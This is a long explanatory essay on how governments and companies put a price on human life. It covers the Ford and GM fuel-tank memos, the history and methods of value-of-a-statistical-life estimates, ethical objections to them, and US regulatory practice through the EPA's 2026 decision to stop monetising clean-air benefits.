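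Ivey then estimated the value of preventing such fires in new cars. Since the newest model year made up about 11% of the cars on the road, he assigned it 55 of the 500 deaths. At $200,000 per death, the total was $11 million, or $2.20 for each of the 5 million new cars.

The $2.20 is much too low even on Ivey's own assumptions, because he counted only one year of deaths, and a car built in 1973 could still catch fire in 1980. If the number of cars on the road stays constant, the 5 million cars from one model year will account for about 500 deaths over their lifetimes. Preventing all of them is then worth $20 a car, about nine times Ivey's figure.

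The difference could easily change the decision. Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, says GM put the cost of protecting fuel tanks at around $8.59 a vehicle. A repair at that price seems not worth making if the benefit is at most $2.20, but if preventing all the deaths is worth $20 a vehicle, the repair breaks even by preventing 43% of them. The share it would actually prevent is uncertain, because Ivey's figure of 500 deaths was a maximum and included people who died from the impact.

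Ivey made no recommendation, and he ended the memo by writing that a human death "is really beyond value, subjectively". Jalopnik says that his managers then decided $2.20 was too expensive, but gives no evidence. The memo's purpose is also disputed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer's Memo Returns to Haunt GM*, Ivey told a company lawyer in 1981 that he had written it for managers at GM's Oldsmobile division, to see how much they could spend on fuel systems. He later testified that he couldn't remember why he wrote it, and GM's lawyers kept it away from juries for years by calling it one man's intellectual exercise.

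In 1999 a Los Angeles jury in Anderson v. General Motors ordered the company to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned when a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers had shown the jury the memo and the notes of Ivey's interviews, and argued that GM was callous and deceitful. The punitive part of the award later fell to about $1 billion. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the jurors were punishing GM for pricing a life and how much for hiding the memo. Experimenters have since used mock juries to study how people react to firms that price lives.

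### Ford's sum at a modern price

The US Department of Transportation now values a prevented death at $14.2 million (base year 2025), a figure based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Consumer prices have risen a little more than sevenfold since 1973, so Ford's $11 is about $80 in today's money. The table compares the original calculation with a new one that leaves out injuries and vehicle losses.

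| | 1973 memo | Modern price |
|---|---|---|
| 180 deaths | $36 million | about $2.6 billion |
| Injuries and vehicles | $13.5 million | left out |
| Total benefit | $49.5 million | about $2.6 billion |
| Cost for 12.5 million vehicles | $137.5 million | about $1 billion |

The answer reverses, and the rule would be worth its cost even if it prevented only about 70 deaths a year instead of 180. Inflation alone would have raised the $200,000 figure to only about $1.5 million. Most of the increase comes from counting something other than lost earnings.

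The 2025 value of $14.2 million per life is about $2 million in 1973 money. People were poorer in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but the rule would have passed the memo's cost-benefit test even if they had valued their safety at only half the modern figure, because the memo's costs and benefits balance at $689,000 per life.

Ford's injury count was also weak. Mother Jones objected that Ford had assumed one burn injury for each death, when a burn specialist put the ratio at ten to one. With 1,800 injuries at $67,000 each, the total benefit rises to about $158 million, more than the cost, even with a death still priced at $200,000. This assumes that the extra injuries were as serious as the ones Ford counted, which is doubtful, but a total of about 1,500 such injuries would have been enough for the benefit to match the cost.

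A separate calculation for the Pinto alone gives a less clear result. Making the $15.30 set of changes to 2 million cars would have cost Ford about $31 million. If 30 people died in fires, their deaths come to $6 million at the government's figure of $200,000 each, and the changes fail the cost-benefit test. At $2 million each, the deaths come to $60 million, and the changes pass if they would have prevented slightly more than half of them. The court also mentioned a $2.35 shield between the axle and the tank, which would have cost less than $5 million for the same cars. The shield passes even at $200,000 per death if it would have saved 24 of the 30 people, so someone who accepted the government's low figure still had reason to consider it seriously.

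### Three objections that the Pinto story mixes together

Some people who find the memo shocking object that $200,000 was far too little for a life. Redoing the calculation with a higher figure resolves that objection, and they should welcome the result, because it supports the safety rule.

Others think a company or a government shouldn't put any price on a life, so they have no reason to prefer $14.2 million to $200,000, even though using the higher figure would save more people. Correcting Ford's arithmetic doesn't answer their objection. But they still need some other way to decide how much protection is enough, since, as Ivey pointed out, no car that runs on a flammable fuel can be safe from fire in every accident.

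Another complaint is that a company counts only its own costs. Suppose a defect does $50 million of harm, but the victims recover only $10 million in court. A $20 million repair would then benefit society but lose the company money. This objection doesn't apply to the rollover memo, because Ford's analysts counted deaths in every make of car at the government's price, although they had an obvious interest in the answer. It applies better to the 1971 report. The court describes what Ford would save by waiting, but mentions no estimate in the report of how many people would burn in the meantime.

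This makes the public reaction to the memo a little perverse. About two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Schwartz believed many companies were reluctant to do so because jurors found such calculations unconscionable. If jurors punish a company for writing down a price for burn deaths, its managers have a reason to leave the deaths out of their paperwork, which brings them closer to the McNamara fallacy.

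## Valuation studies: how a reduced risk of death is priced

The $200,000 per death that Ford and GM used in 1973 consisted mostly of lost wages. Economists have since replaced lost earnings with what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. Adjusted for inflation, the official US figure is now about ten times as high.

### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the change to an embarrassment at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. Edwin Paxson's team compared more than 400,000 mixes of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage for a fixed budget. They recommended sending a large number of cheap propeller planes, many of them decoys, and accepted that the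 Soviets would shoot down a lot of them. The team left the crews' lives out of the calculation because they saw no way to quantify them. The generals, many of them former pilots, were furious.

This was the McNamara fallacy two decades before Yankelovich named it, and people at RAND recognised the mistake. Edward Barlow, who led the next big study, warned that factors analysts couldn't yet quantify "tend to be omitted from serious consideration".

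Jack Hirshleifer, a RAND economist, thought analysts should look for a price for an airman's life. If the Air Force would rather lose $15,000 of equipment than an airman, his life should count for at least $15,000, even if training a replacement cost only $10,000. Charles Hitch and Roland McKean disagreed, preferring to show commanders the trade-off between money and casualties and let them choose.

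In 1963 Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, wrote a doctoral thesis on the problem under the economist Thomas Schelling. From the cost of an escape capsule the Air Force had chosen for its B-58 bomber, he worked out that it valued a pilot's life at a minimum of between $1.17 million and $9 million. Carlson also noticed that pilots accepted extra danger for $2,280 a year in hazard pay, but he calculated a price per life only from their commanders' choices.

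In "The Life You Save May Be Your Own" (1968), Schelling based the value of a reduced risk of death on the choices of the people at risk. He asked what it is worth to reduce the probability of death, and to whom, and set aside the worth of a human life as too awesome a question for an economist. He answered that the reduction is worth something to the people who may die. An economist can find out how much only by seeing what they pay for it or asking them, as with a bottle of cola. Lost earnings are a poor substitute for this information.

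### One expected death

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, meaning one death on average, so their value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Even if the risk remained, there is about a 37% chance that nobody in the group would die from it.

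The figure comes from the rate at which a person trades wealth for a better chance of survival. Let *p* be her probability of dying this year and *w* her wealth. Let *L*(*w*) be her utility, or well-being, if she lives, and *D*(*w*) her utility if she dies and leaves the money to others. Her expected utility is

(1 − *p*) × *L*(*w*) + *p* × *D*(*w*)

A small cut in her risk raises this by the size of the cut times *L*(*w*) − *D*(*w*), which is how much better it is for her to live than to die. A small payment lowers it by the size of the payment times the value to her of one more dollar. That value is *L*′(*w*) if she lives and *D*′(*w*) if she dies, so on average it is (1 − *p*) × *L*′(*w*) + *p* × *D*′(*w*). The most she will pay is the amount at which the gain and the loss are equal. Dividing that payment by the cut in risk gives

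value of a statistical life = [*L*(*w*) − *D*(*w*)] / [(1 − *p*) × *L*′(*w*) + *p* × *D*′(*w*)]

If an extra dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to a person and living is worth 14.2 million units more than dying, she will pay up to $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death.

A person's value of a statistical life depends on how much they want to live, but also on how much they need the money. Two people with an equally strong wish to live can have very different values because one of them is poor. So valuation studies can show how people trade small risks for money, but not what a life is worth. For this reason, the economist Trudy Cameron considers the name "value of a statistical life" a colossal failure of marketing. According to Banzhaf, she would rather speak of people's "willingness to swap" money for "microrisks".

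### Wage studies

One way to find the rate is to look at jobs. If two jobs are otherwise alike, an employer has to pay more to fill the more dangerous one. Researchers collect the wages of thousands of workers, look up the death rate in each worker's industry and occupation, and estimate an equation such as

yearly wage = *a* + *b* × (risk of death) + *c* × (other characteristics) + error

The other characteristics include schooling and experience, and *c* stands for their coefficients, one for each. The researchers want to estimate *b*, the difference in pay that goes with a difference in risk among workers who are otherwise similar. Suppose workers who face an extra 1 in 25,000 risk of death each year earn $568 more a year. A group of 25,000 such workers earns an extra $14.2 million a year, and on average one more of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is again $14.2 million.

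This only works if the equation includes everything that affects pay and is correlated with the risk of death. Jobs with a higher risk of death also tend to have a higher risk of injury. If $168 of the $568 is compensation for the risk of injury, the risk of death accounts for only $400, and the estimated value falls to $10 million. The estimate can also be too low, because people who can earn more can afford to turn down dangerous work. Dangerous jobs are then left to people who would earn less in any job, which hides some of the extra pay for risk.

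Researchers also need good records of who dies at work. If they assign the wrong risks to workers, pay will seem to depend on risk less than it does. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* points out that most countries lack detailed enough data. In *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives a wage study a top score for quality only if the researchers used the US Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, took non-fatal injuries into account, and used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes a worker's risk and affects pay only through that risk.

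Even a perfect equation describes only people who take risky jobs. It also assumes they have a fair idea of the danger and some choice about accepting it.

### Surveys

Surveys can include people without jobs and cover risks that have nothing to do with work. Interviewers tell people their current risk of dying from some cause, often with a picture to make the small number easier to grasp. They then describe an imaginary programme that would reduce that risk. They may ask whether the person would pay a stated price, which varies from one person to the next, or ask them to choose among several options with different risks and costs. The researchers then estimate the average amount people would pay and divide it by the reduction in risk.

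Many people find small probabilities hard to think about. A person who would pay $142 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 should be willing to pay almost twice as much to remove a risk of 2 in 100,000. If he says $142 in both cases, the smaller reduction implies a value of $14.2 million and the larger one $7.1 million, so the estimate depends largely on which reduction the researchers ask about. They can check for this by varying the size of the reduction. The OECD's reviewers give a study a top score only if it includes such a check, states the present risk clearly and uses visual aids.

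Answers can also change over time. The OECD's reviewers cite Alberini and Ščasný, who ran the same survey on cancer risks in 2014 and 2019 and found the value had risen by 41%. They attribute this to higher incomes and less dread of cancer. In China, Hammitt and colleagues found a 25-fold increase over 11 years. Growing incomes can explain it only if the value rises by 3% for every 1% rise in income, which is high compared with other studies.

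### How much the estimates disagree

By 2014, researchers had carried out at least 14 statistical reviews of these estimates, more than for any other topic in economics, according to *Best estimate selection bias in the value of a statistical life*. Banzhaf later combined six such reviews.

A single study often produces many estimates. Newbold, Dockins and colleagues (2025) developed a method that groups related estimates, so that a study with a dozen estimates doesn't count as a dozen studies. An earlier version of their paper, *A two-stage random-effects meta-analysis of value per statistical life estimates*, applied the method to 88 American estimates from 18 studies.

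The OECD's recent review is among the most careful. Its reviewers used studies published from 2009 to 2024 and registered their search procedure in advance, which made it harder to pick studies that suited a conclusion. *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives values of $7.1 million for OECD countries, $8.4 million for the European Union and $8.5 million for the United States.

These figures are in 2022 dollars. The US Department of Transportation's value for that year is $12.5 million, almost 50% higher than the OECD's figure for the United States. The department started from the $9.1 million in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* and has since adjusted it only for prices and incomes. That guidance also told analysts to try values of $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Scaled to the current figure, that range would be about $8 million to $20 million.

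Publication bias could matter more than any of this. Suppose the true value is $3 million, and studies with poor data produce estimates spread evenly between minus $5 million and $11 million. A negative estimate means that workers accept lower pay for a higher chance of dying, so a researcher who gets one will probably assume something went wrong and leave it unpublished. If all the negative estimates go unpublished, the rest average $5.5 million. Reviewers can't find the unpublished estimates, but they can compare precise studies with imprecise ones. Errors in the imprecise estimates should fall on both sides of the true value, so if most of these estimates are higher than the precise ones, some low ones are probably missing.

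Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found that correcting for this bias cuts the average estimate from wage studies by 70 to 80%. *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates* attributes about 90% of the average published value from surveys to the bias, perhaps because high American estimates influence what researchers in other rich countries consider plausible. The economist Viscusi, in *The Role of Publication Selection Bias*, replied that the bias is not statistically significant in wage studies that use the newer census of workplace deaths. That is a good reason to prefer those studies, though they may still have a bias that is not statistically significant.

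The dispute could change decisions such as the one on Ford's rollover rule, which breaks even at $689,000 per death. Today's official value is equivalent to about $2 million in 1973 money. If it needed the 70% cut that Doucouliagos and colleagues found for the average wage study, the correct figure would be about $600,000, and the rule would narrowly fail on deaths alone.

### Broome's objection

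All these methods involve asking people about risk before anyone knows who will die. In *Trying to Value a Life*, the philosopher Broome (1978) argued that this takes unfair advantage of their ignorance.

He was criticising the compensation test, which approves a project if those who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. No amount of money can compensate someone for being killed, because a dead person can't spend it. A project that is certain to kill a known person therefore has an infinite cost. The economist E. J. Mishan avoided this result by basing the calculation on compensation for the risk of death. If a project exposes each of 100,000 people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each would accept $142 to bear it, one death is expected and the total compensation is $14.2 million.

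Broome imagined a government that wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare and fatal disease. The government knows who has the disease but hasn't told them. People will accept modest compensation for the small chance that they are ill, so the closure passes the test. If the patients had known, they would have refused any sum. In another of his cases, a project has an infinite cost if it kills one known person but a finite cost if it kills a thousand unknown people. And if people ignore a risk of one in ten million, the government of a country of 50 million could kill five people at random and record no cost.

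One possible objection is that the government in the first case does wrong by hiding test results from sick people, which has nothing to do with pricing, whereas a highway department that builds a junction has no list of future victims to hide. Broome anticipated this. He thought it hardly mattered whether anybody could find out the names, since the department knows that someone will die and that no payment will be enough for that person.

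Another defence of the method is that everyone at risk would accept the deal, so a government that rejects it to protect the one who will die overrules all of them, including him. Broome's answer was that they accept only because they don't know their own future. But people make almost every choice without knowing how it will turn out. A man who dies on the way to a football match would have stayed at home if he had known, and it doesn't follow that he was wrong to go. This defence seems right for risks that people choose for themselves, but it is weaker when a government imposes the risk, especially if it never pays the compensation.

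The infinite cost also disappears when the project saves people. Someone certain to die can offer everything he owns, which for most people is far less than $14.2 million. A group of 100,000 people would pay $14.2 million to save one unknown member, but once they know who it is, he might be able to raise only $200,000 for himself. Identifying him therefore makes the value placed on his life infinite if the government needs his consent to kill him, but limits it to what he can pay if he has to fund his own rescue.

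Neither figure is a sensible guide to how much his life matters, which supports Broome's wider point that money is a bad measure of very large losses. Broome didn't claim that life has infinite value. He wrote that no number of roses would compensate a person for a major loss either, but that this shows only the limits of what roses can compensate for. A project that kills someone may still do more good than harm, but we can't use the compensation test to find out whether it does.

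Jones-Lee (1979) replied to Broome in the same journal with *Trying to value a life*. In *Murdering Statistical Lives...?*, Linnerooth examined why the public seems to prefer rescuing a known person, such as a trapped miner, to preventing future deaths among strangers.

### Why poorer people get a lower number

Under the formula, richer people have a higher value of a statistical life because they can usually expect a more comfortable life if they survive and because they miss each dollar less. The OECD's reviewers consider income perhaps the most important influence on the value. In *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, they put the value at about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries.

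In 1995, economists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, caused a public row over how they added up the damage from global warming. They valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and one in a poor country at roughly a tenth of that. Critics, including officials from developing countries, objected that this gave the least weight to the deaths of people who had done the least to cause the problem. The panel acknowledged in its summary for policymakers that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

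When poor people are spending their own money, it makes sense to use their own, lower figure because it respects their priorities. If a poor town had to spend up to $14.2 million on road barriers for each death prevented, it would have less left for food and clinics, which its residents might need more.

That justification fails when somebody else creates the risk. Suppose a project saves two people in a rich country, valued at $8 million each, and kills ten people in a poor country, valued at $1 million each. Its benefits are $16 million and its costs are $10 million, so it passes a cost-benefit test even though eight more people die than would without it. Climate change is much more like this project than like the road barriers.

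Broome's recent paper, *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for valuing lives this way in its 2023 estimate of the damage done by carbon emissions. The agency relied on the idea that a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Broome says economists discredited this idea 70 years ago, and he thinks analysts should compare people's well-being directly. They could do this by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar. If one person earns an eighth as much as another and a dollar is worth eight times as much to her, her $1 million counts as $8 million, and most of the gap between the countries disappears.

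US agencies normally use one figure for rich and poor Americans, which departs from willingness to pay. The value also depends on which average income is used. High earners pull up the mean, and the median is generally 10 to 20% lower, so the OECD's reviewers also calculate a value for the median household.

### Older people and children

In 2003 the EPA used a lower value for people over 65 in its analysis of a plan to reduce air pollution, reasoning that they had fewer years left to lose. The public called this the "senior death discount", members of Congress took up the complaint, and the agency gave way. Economists then complained about political interference. According to Banzhaf, the sociologist Marion Fourcade replied that economists are only one voice in such debates and that the public is entitled to reject these prices as demeaning.

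The discount for older people doesn't follow automatically from willingness to pay. An older person has fewer years ahead of her, which lowers the benefit of surviving, but she also has fewer years in which to spend her savings, so she may give up a dollar more easily. Analysts who value each year of life equally are assuming the discount. Pricing years of life instead of deaths can change an estimate substantially. *Two numbers, one decision*, from the British health economics group OHE, cites a study of deaths from summer heat in London. The researchers put the cost at £987 million when they priced each death and £453 million when they priced the years of life lost.

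In April 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value it assigns to preventing a death for people under 18, from the adult value of $13 million to $26 million. Suppose a safety rule for cribs costs $100 million and saves five babies. The benefit would be $65 million at the adult value, less than the rule's cost, but $130 million at the doubled value, which is enough to justify it.

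The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register (2026) notice, it objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, of groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando. The surveys asked about illnesses, not product accidents. The commission also objected that a person's value would halve at 18, that the doubling broke with other agencies' practice, and that it might look like a way to inflate the benefits of regulation. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the research behind the proposal, had herself called the size of the difference uncertain.

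The evidence looks too limited to support a multiple of exactly two. But the accusation of inflating benefits is less convincing, because the final guidance used the doubled value only in sensitivity analysis, where analysts test how much their results depend on an assumption. The commission also didn't show that children and adults should have the same value. Schelling's answer to "worth to whom?" doesn't help much, because small children have no money and don't understand the risk, so the surveys measure what their parents would pay.

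### When the risk is not small

The value of a statistical life is a rate for small changes in risk, and nobody can keep paying that rate as the reductions in risk add up. At that rate, a person who would pay $142 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have to pay $1.42 million to remove a risk of 1 in 10. OHE warns that this is also a problem for climate deaths, which are too numerous to treat as a small change.

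A large risk also makes money less valuable. *Willingness to Pay* discusses a Russian roulette problem in which a player can pay to remove one bullet from a six-chamber gun. A rational player should pay more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none, because with four he may well die anyway and then have little use for the money. People think the opposite. Suppose the player's utility is the square root of his wealth if he lives and zero if he dies. He would pay 56% of his wealth to go from four bullets to three, but only 31% to remove the last one, though each raises his chance of survival by the same amount. In *How to value a person's life*, a later piece, Broome compares money to a measuring rod that keeps changing length.

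In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) applied these values to the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, a person should pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

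Nobody can pay more than they have, so Jones modelled the choice. A person divides her income between consumption and safety for about ten years, and then the danger either kills her or passes. She should spend on safety until another dollar would do her as much good in consumption. This gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

where *s* is the share of income she spends on safety, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk itself, and *V* is the value of her remaining life, counted in years of consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is worth about 180 years of it. With a risk of 1% and a very low *η* of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

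In his main case, Jones assumed that spending could remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. A rough version of the solution gives spending of 40% of GDP, but it doesn't account for each extra dollar buying less safety than the one before and being harder to give up. When Jones included both effects, the answer fell to 15.8% of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

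That calculation leaves out future generations. When Jones included one future generation the same size as the present one, the answer rose to 29.5%. When he kept the selfish version and halved the value of life to $5 million, the answer fell to 8.3%, which is still a very large sum.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similarly large figure with a different model. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a 1% risk. The two results aren't directly comparable, because these payments continue forever and remove the risk completely.

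In Jones's model, the best amount to spend falls to zero if safety spending is only a fifth as effective as in the main case, or if the risk is 0.1%. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs. Valuation studies provide some evidence for the $10 million, but Jones had no comparable evidence on how much safety a dollar buys. He therefore treated every value in a wide range as equally likely, and the 8.1% depends heavily on that choice. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he acknowledged that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

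## The record of regulators: pricing deaths, and ceasing to

Government agencies are the main users of these values. Since 1981, presidents have required US agencies to compare the costs and benefits of their major rules, and for rules that save lives this usually means putting a price on deaths. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths that cleaner air prevents, though it still estimates the cost to industry.

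### The duty to compare

President Carter had agencies analyse the costs of their major rules, and President Reagan had them analyse the benefits too. Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 required an analysis of every rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, according to *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, a legal commentary from Mondaq. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, and agencies have had to assess their major rules under that order ever since, as Robinson (2025) explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. Clinton's order softened Reagan's requirement that benefits outweigh costs where the law allowed it. Benefits now have to justify costs, and agencies should consider effects they can't easily quantify.

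The duty is still in force, but people disagree about which rules it covers. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Speck (2026) reports the case for exempting tax rules that two analysts at the Tax Law Center made that November.

In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, issued Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on how to do the analysis. It replaced them with a new version in 2023 (OMB 2023). The change that mattered most for lives was to the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts shrink future benefits. The 2003 version uses 3% and 7%, and the 2023 version used 2%. A benefit of $1 million in 30 years counts as about $552,000 today at 2%, $412,000 at 3% and $131,000 at 7%.

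In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, and reinstate the 2003 version. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group critical of cost-benefit analysis, confirms that the 2003 version is in force again. That version covers repeals as well as new rules, so an agency that scraps a safety standard is supposed to estimate what people lose.

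Trump's order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), also requires agencies to identify ten rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. It caps the total cost that each agency's new rules may add, and for 2025 the total had to be well below zero. The cap doesn't count benefits, so a rule that costs $100 million and saves a thousand people uses as much of an agency's allowance as one that costs the same and saves nobody.

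### Lives lost by not comparing

Supporters of the duty argue that governments save fewer people when they ignore costs. Their best-known evidence is *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), in which Tengs, Adams and colleagues collected published estimates for 587 American measures, adjusted them to common definitions, and calculated each one's cost per life-year saved. A life-year is one more year of life for one person.

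Tengs and her colleagues found that some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year. The median cost per life-year was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control. At those medians, $1 million buys about 53 life-years through medicine, 21 through injury prevention and a third of one through toxin control.

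Tammy Tengs and John Graham, another member of the team, then asked what the same money could have achieved. They took 185 of the measures and had experts estimate how widely each was used. Tengs wrote in a piece for the NCPA, a free-market think tank, that the measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years, and that spending the money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000. Tengs and Graham estimated that the difference amounted to about 60,000 deaths a year.

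This result required only measuring life-years and adding them across people, without putting a price on a life. So someone who refuses to convert lives into money still has to explain what is wrong with saving twice as many life-years for the same sum. The government needs a price only when it decides how much to spend in total.

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling criticized an older table of this kind, published in 1986 by the OMB economist John Morrall, in "Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions" (1998). She pointed out that many of its most expensive rules had never taken effect, and that Morrall had discounted future deaths at 10% a year. At that rate, preventing a cancer death 30 years from now counts for about 6% of preventing one today, which makes rules against slow-acting poisons look far more expensive. She and the economist Frank Ackerman later made similar objections to the use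 of Tengs's figures. They argued that many of the costly toxin controls were proposals that were never adopted, and that a cost per life-year leaves out the benefits of preventing nonfatal illnesses and protecting wildlife.

The objection about unadopted rules applies to the medians, which reflect what analysts chose to study and reveal little about what the country spends, but not to the 60,000 deaths. Tengs and Graham weighted each measure by how widely it was in use, so a rule that nobody adopted adds nothing to the $21.4 billion. That weighting also means that the waste they found can't lie in the unadopted toxin controls, where many politicians who quoted the number wanted to find it. Morrall answered Heinzerling in 2003 with a new table of rules that agencies had issued, and the cost per life saved still varied enormously.

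A harder problem with the 60,000 estimate is that nobody controls the whole $21.4 billion. A chemical company that is spared a rule that would cost it $10 million doesn't send the money to a vaccination clinic. The estimate is best read as an upper limit on what better choices could save, though even a tenth of it would be 6,000 people a year.

### Leaded petrol and other past decisions

In "Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions" (2005), Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey asked whether a cost-benefit analysis would have approved three government decisions that most people now admire, given what analysts knew at the time.

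Defenders of cost-benefit analysis often cite the removal of lead from petrol as a triumph, because in 1985 the EPA's economists showed that the benefits of a drastic cut far exceeded the costs. Ackerman and his colleagues replied that the EPA had ordered the first cuts in 1973, when nobody could have shown this with numbers. Much of the evidence came from the cuts themselves. As Americans burned less leaded petrol in the late 1970s, the lead in their blood fell, and researchers could then estimate how much harm the petrol had been doing. If the EPA had waited to quantify the benefits before acting, it would not have had this evidence.

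The other two cases were the government's decision in the 1960s not to dam the Grand Canyon and its strict 1974 limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, which causes a rare liver cancer. Planners could price the dams' electricity but not an undammed canyon. The predicted costs of the vinyl chloride limit turned out to be far too high. The authors concluded that the analysis would have given the wrong answer in all three cases.

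They chose the cases, though, and picked decisions they already believed were right. A fair test would also include precautionary rules that turned out to be expensive mistakes. The lead case also supports cost-benefit analysis more than they allow. The Reagan administration came into office considering looser lead limits, and the 1985 analysis helped persuade it to cut them by about 90% instead. Cost-benefit analysis would probably have blocked a good decision in 1973, because no one had yet measured the harm, but it helped bring about a better one twelve years later.

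### January 2026: the EPA stops pricing cleaner air

The EPA announced its change in a minor rule on emissions from new gas turbines used to generate electricity. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that people breathe deep into their lungs. In its economic analysis of the rule, the EPA (2026) wrote that its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" about the value of reducing these two pollutants. It would stop putting a dollar value on those benefits and report only tons of emissions until it was confident enough in the modelling.

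The agency's reasons included uncertainty about how the risk of death changes at low levels of pollution, about the price of a death, and about the discount rate. It also said the air has become much cleaner. Its most specific objection was to "benefit-per-ton" values, national averages that analysts use when they can't model a rule in full. These averages don't reflect that a ton of nitrogen oxides upwind of a city harms far more people than a ton over an empty plain.

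To calculate a rule's benefit in dollars, analysts estimate the tons of pollution it removes, then how much cleaner the air will be where people live, then how many fewer people will die or fall ill, and finally the value of those lives. Someone who distrusts the prices could skip the last step and publish the number of deaths. The EPA stopped after estimating the tons. It states in its analysis that fine particles are associated with premature death, but it doesn't estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent or cause.

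The costs are still in dollars, to three significant figures. The rule tightens the limits for some turbines and relaxes them for certain large, efficient ones, which burn less fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides. The EPA didn't know how many of these turbines would be built, so it assumed two to four every five years. At a 3% discount rate, its tables imply the following for the years to 2032.

| Large efficient turbines built every five years | Net saving to industry | Change in nitrogen oxides |
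|---|---|---|
| Two | $33.8 million | about 765 tons less |
| Four | $87 million | about 220 tons more |

Measured in dollars, the rule looks better in the scenario where it makes the air dirtier. The savings also include 30 years of fuel for each turbine, while the estimate of tons of pollution ends in 2032.

The health benefits left out of the final rule were small. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, reports health benefits of up to $670 million for the Biden administration's 2024 proposal, but that proposal was stricter, so the final rule left out much less.

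The change also made no legal difference to the turbine limits, as Mondaq's commentary points out. Under this part of the Clean Air Act, the EPA picks the best proven technology, taking its cost into account, and sets a limit that the technology can achieve, without weighing dollars against health. A federal court held in 1973 that the law didn't require "a quantified cost-benefit analysis", partly because the benefits were so hard to quantify. In the Biden-era proposal, the EPA had also said that its review of costs wasn't meant to be such an analysis.

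When critics accused the agency of valuing life at nothing, it answered that not monetising an effect is different from not considering it.

### The rebuttal

In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) examined the agency's reasons one by one. Both work at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he is partly defending his own work.

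They deny that the EPA used to hide its uncertainty. The software produces a range for every estimate of deaths and dollars, and the agency ran extra calculations with different assumptions. When the National Academies, which advise the government on science, asked for a better account of the uncertainty about the link between particles and mortality, the EPA surveyed experts and used the results in dozens of analyses. The reinstated Circular A-4 tells agencies to report the full range of possible outcomes and a central estimate. An agency worried about false precision could therefore publish a wider range.

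This seems true of the analyses, but less so of the publicity. When the EPA announced a tighter limit on fine particles in 2024, it claimed the limit would prevent "up to 4,500" premature deaths and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. The press release gave only the top of the range.

The agency had also suggested that benefits might not count where the air already meets the national standard. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the standard reflects a policy judgement about where the evidence is strongest, and that pollution still causes deaths just below it. Expert reviews have generally supported a straight-line relationship between pollution and harm, with no safe threshold. Some recent studies find that each extra unit of pollution does more harm in clean air than in dirty air, so the uncertainty could mean the old estimates were too low.

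Another complaint was that most of the benefits came from reducing particles, even when a rule targeted something else. Hubbell and Krupnick think a benefit should count whether or not anyone intended it. In 1974 Congress set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel, and fewer people died on the roads. It would be strange to assess that law without counting the lives saved.

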